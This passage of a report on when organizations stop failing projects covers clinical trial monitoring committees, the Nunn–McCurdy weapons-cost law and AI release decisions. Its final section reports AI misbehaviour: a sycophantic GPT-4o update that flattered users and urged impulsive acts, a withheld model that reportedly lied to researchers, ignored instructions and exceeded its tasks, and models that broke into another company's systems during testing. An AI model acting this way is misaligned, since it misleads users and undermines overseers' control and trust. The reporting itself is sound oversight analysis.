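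An MIT Sloan Management Review article recommends outside auditors partly because they were important in both the Denver and London cases. But the researchers chose these cases to study how organizations retreat, so both ended in one. They can show how a review contributed to stopping a project, but not how often reviews work.

Studying only terminated projects can make an intervention look more effective than it is. Suppose 100 organizations each have a failing software project. Eighty hire an outside consultant, and ten of those stop their projects. Of the 20 that hire nobody, two stop. Researchers who study only the 12 stopped projects will find a consultant in ten of them, or 83%, and may conclude that consultants are the main reason projects stop. Yet 12.5% of the projects with a consultant stopped, compared with 10% of those without one. Sarangee and colleagues' study of 15 terminated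 products has the same problem. To avoid it, researchers would have to follow every project that reached a review, including sound projects and those that continued. Medical researchers can do this more easily because they often schedule their reviews of a trial's data before the first patient enrols.

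## Clinical trials: stopping boundaries and independent monitoring committees

A clinical trial of a new drug usually compares patients who take it with patients who take a placebo or the standard treatment. If the drug is harmful, every extra month of the trial may cause more deaths, and the researchers who designed the trial may be slow to accept that the drug is harmful. Many trials therefore have a data monitoring committee, a small group of outside experts who examine the results at scheduled points and recommend whether to continue, using stopping rules written before the first results arrive. This combines limits set in advance, scheduled reviews and evaluators who did not design the trial.

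An advisory group to the US National Heart Institute proposed independent monitoring committees in 1967, nine years before Staw published his experiment. According to *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the group thought that people closely involved in a trial could not be fully objective about its early results. The case for replacing a manager rests on a similar idea, but the group wanted to protect patients and keep trial results credible, not to reduce escalation. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned some trials to have a committee to test whether it reduces escalation. *Issues in data monitoring and interim analysis of trials* (Grant, Altman and colleagues, 2005) still listed how committees work and reach decisions among the subjects that needed research.

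### What the committee sees and what the sponsor doesn't

The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, usually appoints the committee. Most members are doctors who know the disease, and at least one is a statistician. Members can't help run the trial or have financial ties to the sponsor beyond their pay for committee work. The FDA also advises against appointing people with strong views about the treatment, which is sensible because successors who favour a project often continue it. In a focus group run by the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, a public-private partnership, committee members worried that even helping to design a trial could give them a stake in its outcome (CTTI, 2015).

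Before anyone analyses early results, the committee and the sponsor agree on a charter that sets out when the committee will meet, what data it will examine and what it can recommend. A statistician with no part in running the trial then prepares a report for each meeting. The open part covers matters such as recruitment and dropouts for all patients combined, and the sponsor can discuss it with the committee. The closed part, which only the committee and the statistician see, compares the treatment groups.

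This secrecy protects the trial from bias, since doctors who knew a drug was doing better than the placebo might not want to enrol patients who could get the placebo. It also removes an opportunity for escalation, because a sponsor that hasn't seen bad results can't interpret them too favourably, as enthusiasts did in the valve experiment.

After the closed session, the committee recommends continuing, changing, pausing or stopping the trial. It usually recommends continuing, in which case its report can be a single sentence. If it recommends a change, it gives the sponsor only the data the sponsor needs to decide.

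The sponsor makes the final decision. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), whose guidelines drug regulators in many countries share, gives the committee the same advisory role. It also expects members to have relevant expertise, manage their conflicts of interest and document their decisions. These provisions took effect in the European Union in July 2025, according to EMA's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*.

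### Why early looks need stricter thresholds

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. With a single test, a drug that does nothing therefore has about a 5% chance of producing a false positive. If researchers test the data five times as they accumulate and stop at the first significant result, that chance rises to about 14%. With ten tests, it is about 19%.

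Statisticians deal with this by setting a stopping boundary, a stricter threshold for each look at the data that keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. The best-known boundary, which Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979, requires overwhelming evidence at first and much less later. The table applies it to an invented trial with 2,000 patients, half of whom get the drug. A fifth of all patients die, and the committee looks five times. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

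| Look | Patients per group so far | p-value needed to stop (O'Brien–Fleming) | Gap in deaths needed, ordinary 5% test | Gap in deaths needed, O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.000005 | 16 | 37 |
| 2 | 400 | 0.0013 | 23 | 37 |
| 3 | 600 | 0.0084 | 28 | 37 |
| 4 | 800 | 0.023 | 32 | 37 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.041 | 36 | 37 |

In this trial, the boundary is a gap of 37 deaths between the two groups at every look. At the first look, when about 80 patients have died, that means roughly 59 deaths in one group and 22 in the other. By the last look, 218 deaths against 181 would be enough. A trial that tested its results only once, at the end, would need a gap of 36, so the early looks raise the final requirement by only one death.

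Stuart Pocock's alternative uses the same p-value threshold, about 0.016, at all five looks. It would stop this trial at the first look if the gap reached 20 deaths, but would need a gap of 44 at the last look. A sponsor that chooses it can stop sooner when a drug works very well, but is more likely to miss a modest benefit.

### Harm, benefit and futility

A committee can recommend stopping a trial because the treatment is harming patients, because it clearly works, or because of futility, meaning the trial has little chance of success even if it runs to the end.

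The FDA notes that committees usually require less proof of harm than of benefit. They can also recommend milder steps than stopping, such as lowering the dose, excluding the patients most at risk, or telling everyone in the trial about a newly discovered danger.

Futility is harder to judge because it depends on a forecast. Suppose the designers of the invented trial hoped that the drug would prevent ten deaths in every 200 patients who took it. At the third look, the drug group has only five fewer deaths than the comparison group, and the trial needs a difference of 37 by the end to succeed. Its chance of success is about 15% if the remaining patients benefit as much as the designers hoped, but below 1% if they benefit only as much as the patients so far. Under a rule to stop below 10%, the trial would continue on the first assumption and end on the second. A sponsor could therefore make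 a futility rule lenient by assuming the benefit it hopes for, much as a manager can set too low a sales target for her own product.

### Heart drugs that did what doctors wanted

In the 1980s, doctors commonly gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats. Patients with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs reduced the beats, so it seemed reasonable to assume that they saved lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began testing this assumption in 1987 with encainide, flecainide and moricizine. It compared drug and placebo only in patients whose extra beats had already responded to one of the drugs, so the treatment was working in all of them by the measure doctors were using.

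The investigators planned a statistical test only for benefit. The monitoring committee persuaded them to make it stricter and add a boundary for harm. At first the committee saw the groups labeled by code letters, and when a gap in deaths appeared in 1988, its members chose not to find out which group was taking the drugs. They found out in April 1989 and recommended stopping encainide and flecainide.

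The investigators followed the advice. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991, they reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

The committee might have acted sooner if it had known from the start which group was which. A member of a CTTI focus group complained that experts who see only "A vs. B" end up guessing what is going on. The FDA now recommends giving committees full access, though some trials still keep the groups coded.

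The deaths also show why stopping a trial for harm should require less evidence than stopping it for benefit. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about seven times in 100,000, by a rough calculation from the final counts. That is strong evidence, but it would not have met the O'Brien–Fleming threshold at the first of five looks. A committee that required as much proof of harm as of benefit could have left patients on the drugs for months longer.

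The early results had shown neither benefit nor harm from moricizine, the third drug, so the investigators continued testing it, though this may look like escalation after two similar drugs had failed. They stopped in 1991 for two reasons. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine had died or suffered cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who weren't taking it. The trial also had less than an 8% chance of showing a longer-term benefit.

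### Benefits that shrink when the trial continues

Stopping early for benefit tends to exaggerate the benefit, even when the drug works. Suppose the drug in the invented trial prevents five deaths per 100 patients. The trial has about a 7% chance of crossing the O'Brien–Fleming boundary by the second look, but crossing it at that look requires a gap of 37 deaths between groups of 400 patients. The trial would therefore report that the drug prevents at least nine deaths per 100 patients, nearly twice the true number. The boundary limits the chance that an ineffective drug will appear to work, but it doesn't correct this exaggeration.

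In 2010, Bassler and colleagues looked for this exaggeration by comparing 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same questions that were not. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. For example, if a treatment reduced deaths from 100 to 80 in the completed trials, the reduction in the stopped trials would typically be to about 57. The exaggeration was greatest in trials that had recorded few deaths or other outcomes, and it occurred even in trials with a formal stopping rule.

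The comparison probably overstates the problem. Trials with lucky early results are more likely to stop, so leaving them out makes the treatment look slightly worse than it is. A doctor who averaged all the trials would be misled less than the figure of 0.71 suggests.

A committee can also recommend continuing a trial when an early benefit looks too good. A British leukaemia trial described by Applied Clinical Trials compared five courses of chemotherapy with four. Analyses of the first 340 and 480 patients both showed a large and highly significant improvement in survival with the fifth course. The committee thought the improvement was too large to be plausible and recommended continuing, and the benefit had disappeared by the time the trial had 1,078 patients.

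Stopping would have exposed future patients to an extra course of a toxic treatment that didn't help them. But if the benefit had been real, continuing would have denied it to about 300 of the patients who joined after the second analysis. The decision to continue turned out well, but trials in which a committee's scepticism turned out badly may be less likely to become teaching examples.

### Aducanumab

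Aducanumab is an antibody that Biogen developed to slow Alzheimer's disease by removing amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen tested it in two nearly identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 3,300 patients at 348 sites. Each trial compared a low dose, a high dose and a placebo over 18 months.

The two Phase 3 trials of aducanumab for early Alzheimer's had a futility rule. In March 2019, an analysis from the independent committee indicated that neither trial was likely to meet its main goal, as Lopes reports in *Biogen and Eisai Halt Phase 3 Trials Testing Aducanumab for Early Alzheimer's*. The decision to stop was not based on safety concerns. Biogen ended both trials on 21 March and gave no further doses, according to its *NCT02477800 Synopsis*.

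Six months later, Biogen announced that the forecast had been wrong. Additional data showed that patients on the high dose in EMERGE had declined less than those on placebo. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* gives the scores, which are based on a clinician's ratings of six areas such as memory and personal care and range from 0 to 18, with higher scores being worse. Scores rose by 1.74 points on placebo and 1.35 on the high dose, so decline was 22% slower on the high dose, but the difference was only 0.39 points. *Is Aducanumab for LMICs?* notes that in ENGAGE, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on placebo.

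The futility analysis had combined the data from both trials, according to *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer's Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis*. Poor results in ENGAGE therefore lowered the forecast for EMERGE. Combining the data was reasonable if the drug worked equally well in both trials, as one would expect since they were nearly identical.

Changes to the protocol might explain why the results differed. During the trials, Biogen began allowing more patients to build up to the highest dose. Because the trials enrolled patients at different times, 29% of patients in EMERGE reached full dosing, compared with 22% in ENGAGE (*Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer's disease*). But that gap is small, and the explanation came after the results were known.

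Chance is another possibility. If a drug does nothing, a trial usually has a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding it better than placebo. With two trials, the chance that at least one will do so is about 5%, while the chance that both will is about one in 1,600. A company that can pick the better trial afterwards loses most of the intended protection of running two.

The futility rule caused a false stop if aducanumab slows the disease; otherwise, the rule was right and Biogen's reversal led to several more years of investment in an ineffective drug. Stopping the trials early made it harder to tell whether the drug works, because only 874 patients completed EMERGE and 938 completed ENGAGE, just over half of those who enrolled.

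*Conventional Versus New Treatment* reports that in November 2020, 10 of the FDA's 11 outside advisers voted against the drug and one abstained. The FDA approved it anyway in June 2021, through a programme that lets a company sell a drug while it gathers further proof that patients benefit. Three advisers resigned, and the FDA's acting commissioner asked for an independent investigation of contacts between the agency and Biogen. European and Japanese regulators refused to approve the drug that December.

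Biogen gave up the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab on 31 January 2024, recorded a charge of about $60 million for closing the programme, and ended the trial meant to confirm the drug's benefit. The company wanted to free resources for other treatments, including the newer Alzheimer's drug Leqembi, according to Alzforum's *Adieu to Aduhelm*. Biogen said its decision was not based on safety or efficacy, and patients with prescriptions could continue until November (BrightFocus Foundation's *Alzheimer's Drug Aduhelm to Be Discontinued* (2024)).

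The committee and the futility rule covered only the two trials. Once those ended, Biogen could see all the data and needed no independent approval to revive the drug until the decision reached the regulators. An organization that copies this system would need to decide in advance what evidence could restart a project and who would judge that evidence.

### How often sponsors follow the advice

Committee members who answered CTTI's survey in late 2014 reported that sponsors accept their recommendations. They also said they rarely felt pressure to reach a particular decision, and that any pressure came from other members. The survey had 143 respondents, including 76 committee members, but its response rate is unknown because people could forward the invitation.

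A high acceptance rate may also be weak evidence that sponsors follow advice to stop, because most recommendations are to continue, which is what sponsors want. A sponsor that received 95 recommendations to continue and five to stop could reject two of the five and still follow 98% of the advice.

*A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* covers 52 trials that ended for futility. Investigators stopped 30 of them on the monitoring committee's advice. The committee itself made the decision in three, the sponsor in three, and an executive committee in one. The reports on the other 15 did not say who decided. Only nine reports mentioned an earlier guideline or a threshold that the results had crossed, so many of these decisions may have depended more on judgement than on a written rule. Like the studies of cancelled software projects, the survey covers only cases that were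 stopped, so it can't show how often sponsors continue against advice.

In figures that CTTI presented for mid-stage and late-stage trials between 2007 and 2013, about 21% of trials with a monitoring committee ended early, compared with 12% of those without one. This difference doesn't show that committees make sponsors more willing to stop, because sponsors are more likely to appoint a committee when a trial is dangerous, and trials can also end early because too few patients join.

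### Why advice is hard to ignore

US law requires an independent monitoring committee only for certain emergency research in which patients can't give consent. But once a committee raises a safety concern, the sponsor must investigate whether it has to report the finding to the FDA. If the sponsor ends a trial for safety reasons, it must tell the agency promptly.

Ethics committees add another check, because they must approve every trial and can later suspend or withdraw that approval. The protocol for a Dutch nutrition trial in intensive care, *The impact of high versus standard enteral protein provision on functional recovery*, lets the sponsor reject the monitoring committee's advice, but the sponsor must then send the ethics committee the advice and its reasons for rejecting it. Managers who continue a commercial project against a consultant's advice rarely have to justify the decision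 to someone who can end the project.

Publication works more slowly. ICH expects sponsors to register trials publicly and post the results, so a sponsor that continued a harmful trial against advice would eventually have to publish the extra deaths. That prospect may deter a sponsor from continuing if it expects to finish and report the trial.

All these checks work better when the outcome is easy to measure. In *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC*, the protocol for a bowel cancer trial, the researchers agreed to stop after the first 80 patients if fewer than half of those receiving the new treatment completed the planned surgery. They would also stop if major complications were at least 20% higher than with the standard treatment. An ethics committee can check either condition without knowing much about cancer. Companies can rarely count a product's failures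 so easily, and stage-gate reviews often depend on a forecast that the project team helped write.

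## The Nunn–McCurdy law: ending US weapons programmes that overrun

Since 1982, Congress has used the unit cost of weapons, which is easier to measure than whether a product is failing, to decide when the US Department of Defense must justify continuing a programme. Under the Nunn–McCurdy Act, a programme whose unit cost rises far enough must now end unless the Secretary of Defense certifies that it should continue. Congress sets the threshold from outside the department, like the imposed rules that worked well with executives, but the Secretary, who runs the department, can override it.

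Senator Sam Nunn and Representative David McCurdy promoted the law after the Black Hawk helicopter, the Patriot missile and other weapons ran far over budget. According to *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, a Congressional Research Service (CRS) report, Nunn and McCurdy wanted to make overruns public. McCurdy assumed that the prospect of a bad reaction would force senior officials to ask whether a programme was worth its new price. Senator John Tower, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, compared reporting an overrun afterwards to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks".

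### What the law requires

The law covers only the largest programmes. CRS's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) describes these as programmes expected to cost more than about $525 million in research or $3.1 billion in procurement, in 2020 dollars. Officials calculate the cost per unit both with and without development and construction. They compare each figure with the original baseline, which is the estimate from when full development began, and the current baseline, which is the latest approved revision. A programme is in breach if either figure rises by the percentages below.

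| | Over the current baseline | Over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant breach | 15% | 30% |
| Critical breach | 25% | 50% |

After a significant breach, the department only has to report to Congress. After a critical one, Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary to find the cause and to estimate the cost of finishing the programme as planned, finishing a modified version, or buying an alternative. The Secretary must then end the programme unless he certifies all of the following to Congress, within 60 days of the date when the department's cost report is due:

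- The programme is essential to national security.
- No alternative would meet the military's needs acceptably at a lower cost.
- The department's director of cost assessment considers the new estimate reasonable.
- The programme matters more than the ones that will lose money to pay for it.
- Its managers can control its costs.

The trigger includes sunk costs, because the cost per unit counts money the department has already spent. The review that follows is better designed, because it covers the cost of finishing the programme. But the first condition for keeping a programme is that the Secretary judges it essential to national security, which a Secretary could say of almost any major weapon. Only the third condition, that the new cost estimates are reasonable, requires someone else's agreement, and that person also works for the Secretary.

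Congress made termination the default in 2009, partly because members were concerned that the Defense Department kept programmes going despite chronic overruns. The change may have added little, because the Secretary already had to certify programmes before then and a weapon costing billions of dollars would probably be reviewed anyway.

After certifying a programme, the Secretary must restructure it to deal with the cause of the overrun. The Secretary must also withdraw its latest milestone approval, which lets it be in its current stage. The Pentagon then can't sign most new contracts for the programme until it has a new approval. In 2012 Congress dropped the requirement to withdraw approval for programmes whose unit cost rose mainly because the military changed its order for reasons unrelated to cost, delays or performance.

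Congress may soon change the law again. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, asked Congress to shorten reporting deadlines, include maintenance costs, and require a congressional vote before a programme could continue after a second critical breach. POGO (2026) reported in September that a defence bill passed by the House included two of these three changes, while the Senate committee's bill did not address the law.

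### How many programmes ended

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, counted the early breaches in *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011). The table shows the GAO's figures alongside those from the two CRS reports. The periods overlap, so the rows can't be added together.

| Period | All breaches | Critical breaches | Average per year |
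|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2009 | 74 | 39 | 5.7 |
| 2007–2015 | 37 | 24 | about 4 |
| Ten years from 2012 | 24 | 12 | 2.4 |

Few of these breaches ended a programme. Between 1997 and 2009, 47 of 134 major programmes had a breach, and GAO names only two that the department refused to recertify: the Navy Area missile defence system and the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter. The department also terminated at least five others, but GAO could not tell whether the breach was the reason. CRS counted two more terminations between the 2009 change and 2016: the VH-71 presidential helicopter and a ground radio.

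These figures allow a rough comparison of the law with and without the default. From 1997 to 2008, excluding the VH-71, two of 32 critical breaches (6%) led the department to refuse certification. From 2009 to mid-2015, including the VH-71, two of 21 (10%) led to a termination. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance. Neither source gives the number of certifications, but the department evidently continued most of the other programmes.

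Breaches have become less common, but CRS reports that few analysts credit the law. Other possible reasons include tighter budgets, better cost estimates and fewer new programmes.

### Ways to avoid a breach

Until 2006, the department could avoid a breach by resetting the baseline. Suppose an aircraft costs $100 million, its price rises by 12% four times, and the department resets the baseline after each rise. The aircraft now costs $157 million, but its price has never been 15% above the baseline in force at the time.

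Congress closed this loophole by adding the original baseline as a second comparison. The aircraft would now have a significant breach after the third rise, at $140 million, and a critical one after the fourth. The reports for 2005 were the first to apply the new rule, and GAO found that 13 of the 17 breaches in them were measured against original baselines.

The department can still reset the original baseline after a critical breach. If it certified the aircraft and reset both baselines to $157 million, the next critical breach would come at about $197 million, nearly twice the first estimate. Resetting makes sense if the new estimate is realistic, because the department can't undo past overruns. But a programme's price can then nearly double with only one certification.

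Whether an overrun counts as a breach also depends on how the department groups its purchases. By 2016, the expected procurement costs of two new aircraft carriers had grown by 22.9% and 24%, but neither ship was counted separately because both belonged to a larger programme that had not breached the law's thresholds.

Managers can also change the size of an order. According to a media report cited by CRS, the manager of a Marine Corps attack helicopter programme said it had cut a planned purchase from 105 to 58 "to avoid a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach". A smaller order usually raises the cost per unit because it spreads development costs over fewer aircraft, but the cut could still have avoided a breach if the cancelled helicopters were more expensive than the rest. Like the loan officers who avoided a check by not downgrading a client, these managers could influence the measure that triggered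 the review.

Unit costs can also cause a false alarm. When the Army cut its order for Excalibur artillery shells from 30,000 to 6,264 because it needed fewer, the cost per shell rose by nearly 200%, although the whole programme became 36% cheaper. But a smaller order can hide other problems. The department blamed a breach by the DDG-1000 destroyer programme on a cut from ten ships to three. A later analysis found that the programme had also tried to combine ten new technologies, four of which were immature when it began.

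GAO applied the thresholds to research and development costs alone, which don't depend on the size of the order. By this measure, thirteen programmes that had never breached the thresholds would have done so, nine of them critically.

A breach may also come too late to be useful. Nearly 40% of the breaches GAO counted came after the decision to start production, when managers have fewer ways to restructure a programme. The military's Joint Staff therefore began reviewing some programmes once their costs were 10% over the current baseline or 25% over the original, though in 2011 it was too early to tell whether this prevented critical breaches.

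### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is a nuclear missile that Northrop Grumman is developing to replace the Minuteman III, which is about 50 years old. In January 2024, a little over three years after development began, the Air Force told Congress that Sentinel had a critical breach, with a unit cost at least 37% above the baseline. The Defense Department finished its review that July. It put the total cost at about $141 billion, 81% more than its 2020 estimate, and certified the programme.

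Officials blame the construction work more than the missile itself, Hadley reports in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (2026). The Air Force had hoped to reuse much of the Minuteman infrastructure, but found much of it too old or too expensive to upgrade. In spring 2025 it decided that building 450 new silos would cost less than refurbishing the old ones. It expected to put most of them on land it already owned, but by October 2026 it was considering buying land for up to 120.

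The department also withdrew Sentinel's approval for full development. According to GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026), the Air Force was using the restructuring to reconsider the missile system's requirements and finish the design of the launch sites. Software was still behind schedule, and the first flight had slipped by about four years, to March 2028. Because of the delays, the Air Force may have to keep the Minuteman III until 2050, 14 years longer than planned.

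Work on Sentinel continued without the approval. In September 2026 the programme stacked an inert missile upright. Stassis's *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (2026) reports that the first flight tests are now due in 2027, earlier than GAO's date. The Air Force expects to field the missile in the early 2030s, according to Losey's *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026).

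The new approval was due by the end of 2026. Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* (2026) notes updated cost figures were not ready, and on 5 December an official said approval was near (Wolfe, *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (2026)). The Secretary had 60 days to decide whether to continue Sentinel, but almost two and a half years later the department had not approved a new plan and budget for it.

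If the new baseline is $141 billion and the number of missiles stays the same, Sentinel's next critical breach would come at about $176 billion before inflation, more than twice the 2020 estimate.

### Formality or forced redesign

Critics think the law has little force because the Secretary can override the default. The fact sheet *Amend the Nunn McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight* argues that the Secretary can reinstate a programme however large its overruns or delays. Sentinel fits this criticism, since the department certified it despite an 81% cost increase and has yet to settle its final cost. The department had little reason to refuse certification, because it had wanted the missile from the start.

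The law's defenders can point out that its main purpose was never to cancel weapons. The Sentinel review produced a much higher cost estimate than the one in the Air Force's first notice, and the Air Force then dropped an assumption about the old silos, which had proved wrong. If the country needs a replacement for the Minuteman III, cancelling Sentinel could have been the wrong decision. GAO sees the breach as an opportunity to correct earlier mistakes, but warns that the result depends on how well the Air Force uses it.

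The number of cancellations can't show whether the law works. If fear of the law led managers to fix or end their worst programmes early, most of those that still breached might deserve certification. But the Secretary might also certify nearly every programme, including the bad ones, if the law had no effect.

Of the 47 programmes that breached the law's cost limits between 1997 and 2009, 18 did so more than once, which suggests that restructuring often failed to control costs. But some of the repeat breaches may have come from the new baseline rule rather than new overruns. To learn what happens to costs after certification, researchers would need to compare each programme's final cost with the estimate the department certified.

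Researchers could also compare programmes that just exceeded the critical threshold with those that stayed just below it. If forced redesign works, costs should grow more slowly afterwards in the programmes that exceeded it. The comparison would be fair only if managers couldn't choose which side of the threshold their programmes fell on. Unusually many programmes with cost growth of 23% or 24%, and few at 26%, would suggest that they could.

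For Sentinel, internal planning documents could show whether the Air Force was already considering new silos before January 2024. If it was, the law deserves less credit for the redesign. A breach that led officials to compare options they had previously ignored would be better evidence that the law works.

To judge whether the department certifies the right programmes, researchers would also need to follow the cancelled ones and find out whether the military later bought a substitute, what it cost, and how long troops went without the equipment. They would then need to compare the cost of finishing each weapon with an estimate of its military value, made by someone outside the department before the Secretary decided.

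## AI releases and deployments that were halted, delayed or continued

AI companies don't keep a public record, like the one Congress has on weapons, of their decisions about whether to stop, so the evidence comes from individual cases. The five cases below are a chatbot update that its maker withdrew within days, a model that never reached the public, a promise to pause that a company gave up, a taxi service that a state restricted, and a government debt scheme that ran for years against legal advice. These cases became known because something went wrong or somebody stopped, so they can't show how often AI projects continue when they shouldn't.

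### An update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to several changes that had each looked helpful alone. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score used in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more answers that score well. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably weakened the score's main signal, which had kept flattery in check.

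Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests and a trial with a small number of users, and both looked good. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none measured sycophancy. The only warning came from expert testers who had spent time talking to the model. Some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of their unease, but launched it because the trial users liked it.

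OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and watched the results over the weekend. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed ChatGPT's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later called the launch "the wrong call".

The launch was a mistake, but there is little sign of escalation. OpenAI had no clear evidence of failure when it released the update, and it reversed the decision about a day after it had that evidence. Stopping was also easy because the old version still worked.

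It is harder to say whether the testers should have been able to block the launch. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it didn't report in its account how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out well. If that happened often, a veto would have blocked many good updates. OpenAI nevertheless promised that problems such as deception or a bad personality could block future launches, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trials looked good.

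### A model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI found the problems through its own alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

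During an internal test that summer, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and added new monitoring. The monitoring is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. It also includes a termination default, which is meant to pause the work automatically if staff can't resolve the alert in that time.

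OpenAI also has published thresholds for dangerous abilities. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it had. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released it that month, with stronger safeguards, whereas failing the alignment tests led to a cancellation.

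OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without needing anyone else's approval, which shows that a developer's own tests can stop a release. The company gave up a model it expected to be much better at working without human help. But it was already selling GPT-6 Astra, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). Shelving a model would be harder with no predecessor on sale and no successor a few weeks away.

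The bar was a stopping rule only if OpenAI set it before seeing the results. If managers decided afterwards what was good enough, they could follow the same procedure and approve a similar model in a year when money was tighter or Hugging Face was less fresh in their minds.

OpenAI described its safeguards on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors most uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools, because isolated computers alone had failed to contain the models. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

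### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publicly set itself a stopping rule in September 2023, in its first Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each level would require. If the models became more capable before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

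Anthropic later widened the rule's exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let it do so if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

It was also hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its models would give little help to a novice trying to make chemical or biological weapons, so it introduced stricter safeguards. More than nine months later, after a randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, but this proved little either way, and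 more powerful models were available by the time the slower studies ended.

The requirements at the next thresholds would have been much harder to meet. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people generally took those thresholds to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought models might well reach them within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the protection ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much.

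Karnofsky also says that this put the people assessing the models under "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think they made any unreasonable calls. Their position was much like that of the loan officers who could keep a new evaluator away by not downgrading a client. People have more reason to find that a model hasn't crossed a threshold when the consequence of crossing it is more drastic.

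Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. It argued mainly that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act, that ambiguous test results would persuade few people outside the company, and that no company could meet the highest security standard by itself.

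Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still promises a delay in two situations. One is when Anthropic has a highly capable model, clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and no strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The other is when all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither situation is likely to arise often while the leading companies are only a few months apart. Anthropic also promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and to set public safety goals and grade itself on them.

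The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. The company could therefore rewrite the rule that bound it, just as the executives in the product experiment could rewrite the rules they set themselves.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Williams and Freund think the policy change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning, and that a report that calls the risk too high but still defends the release would get less attention. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise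 it wouldn't keep.

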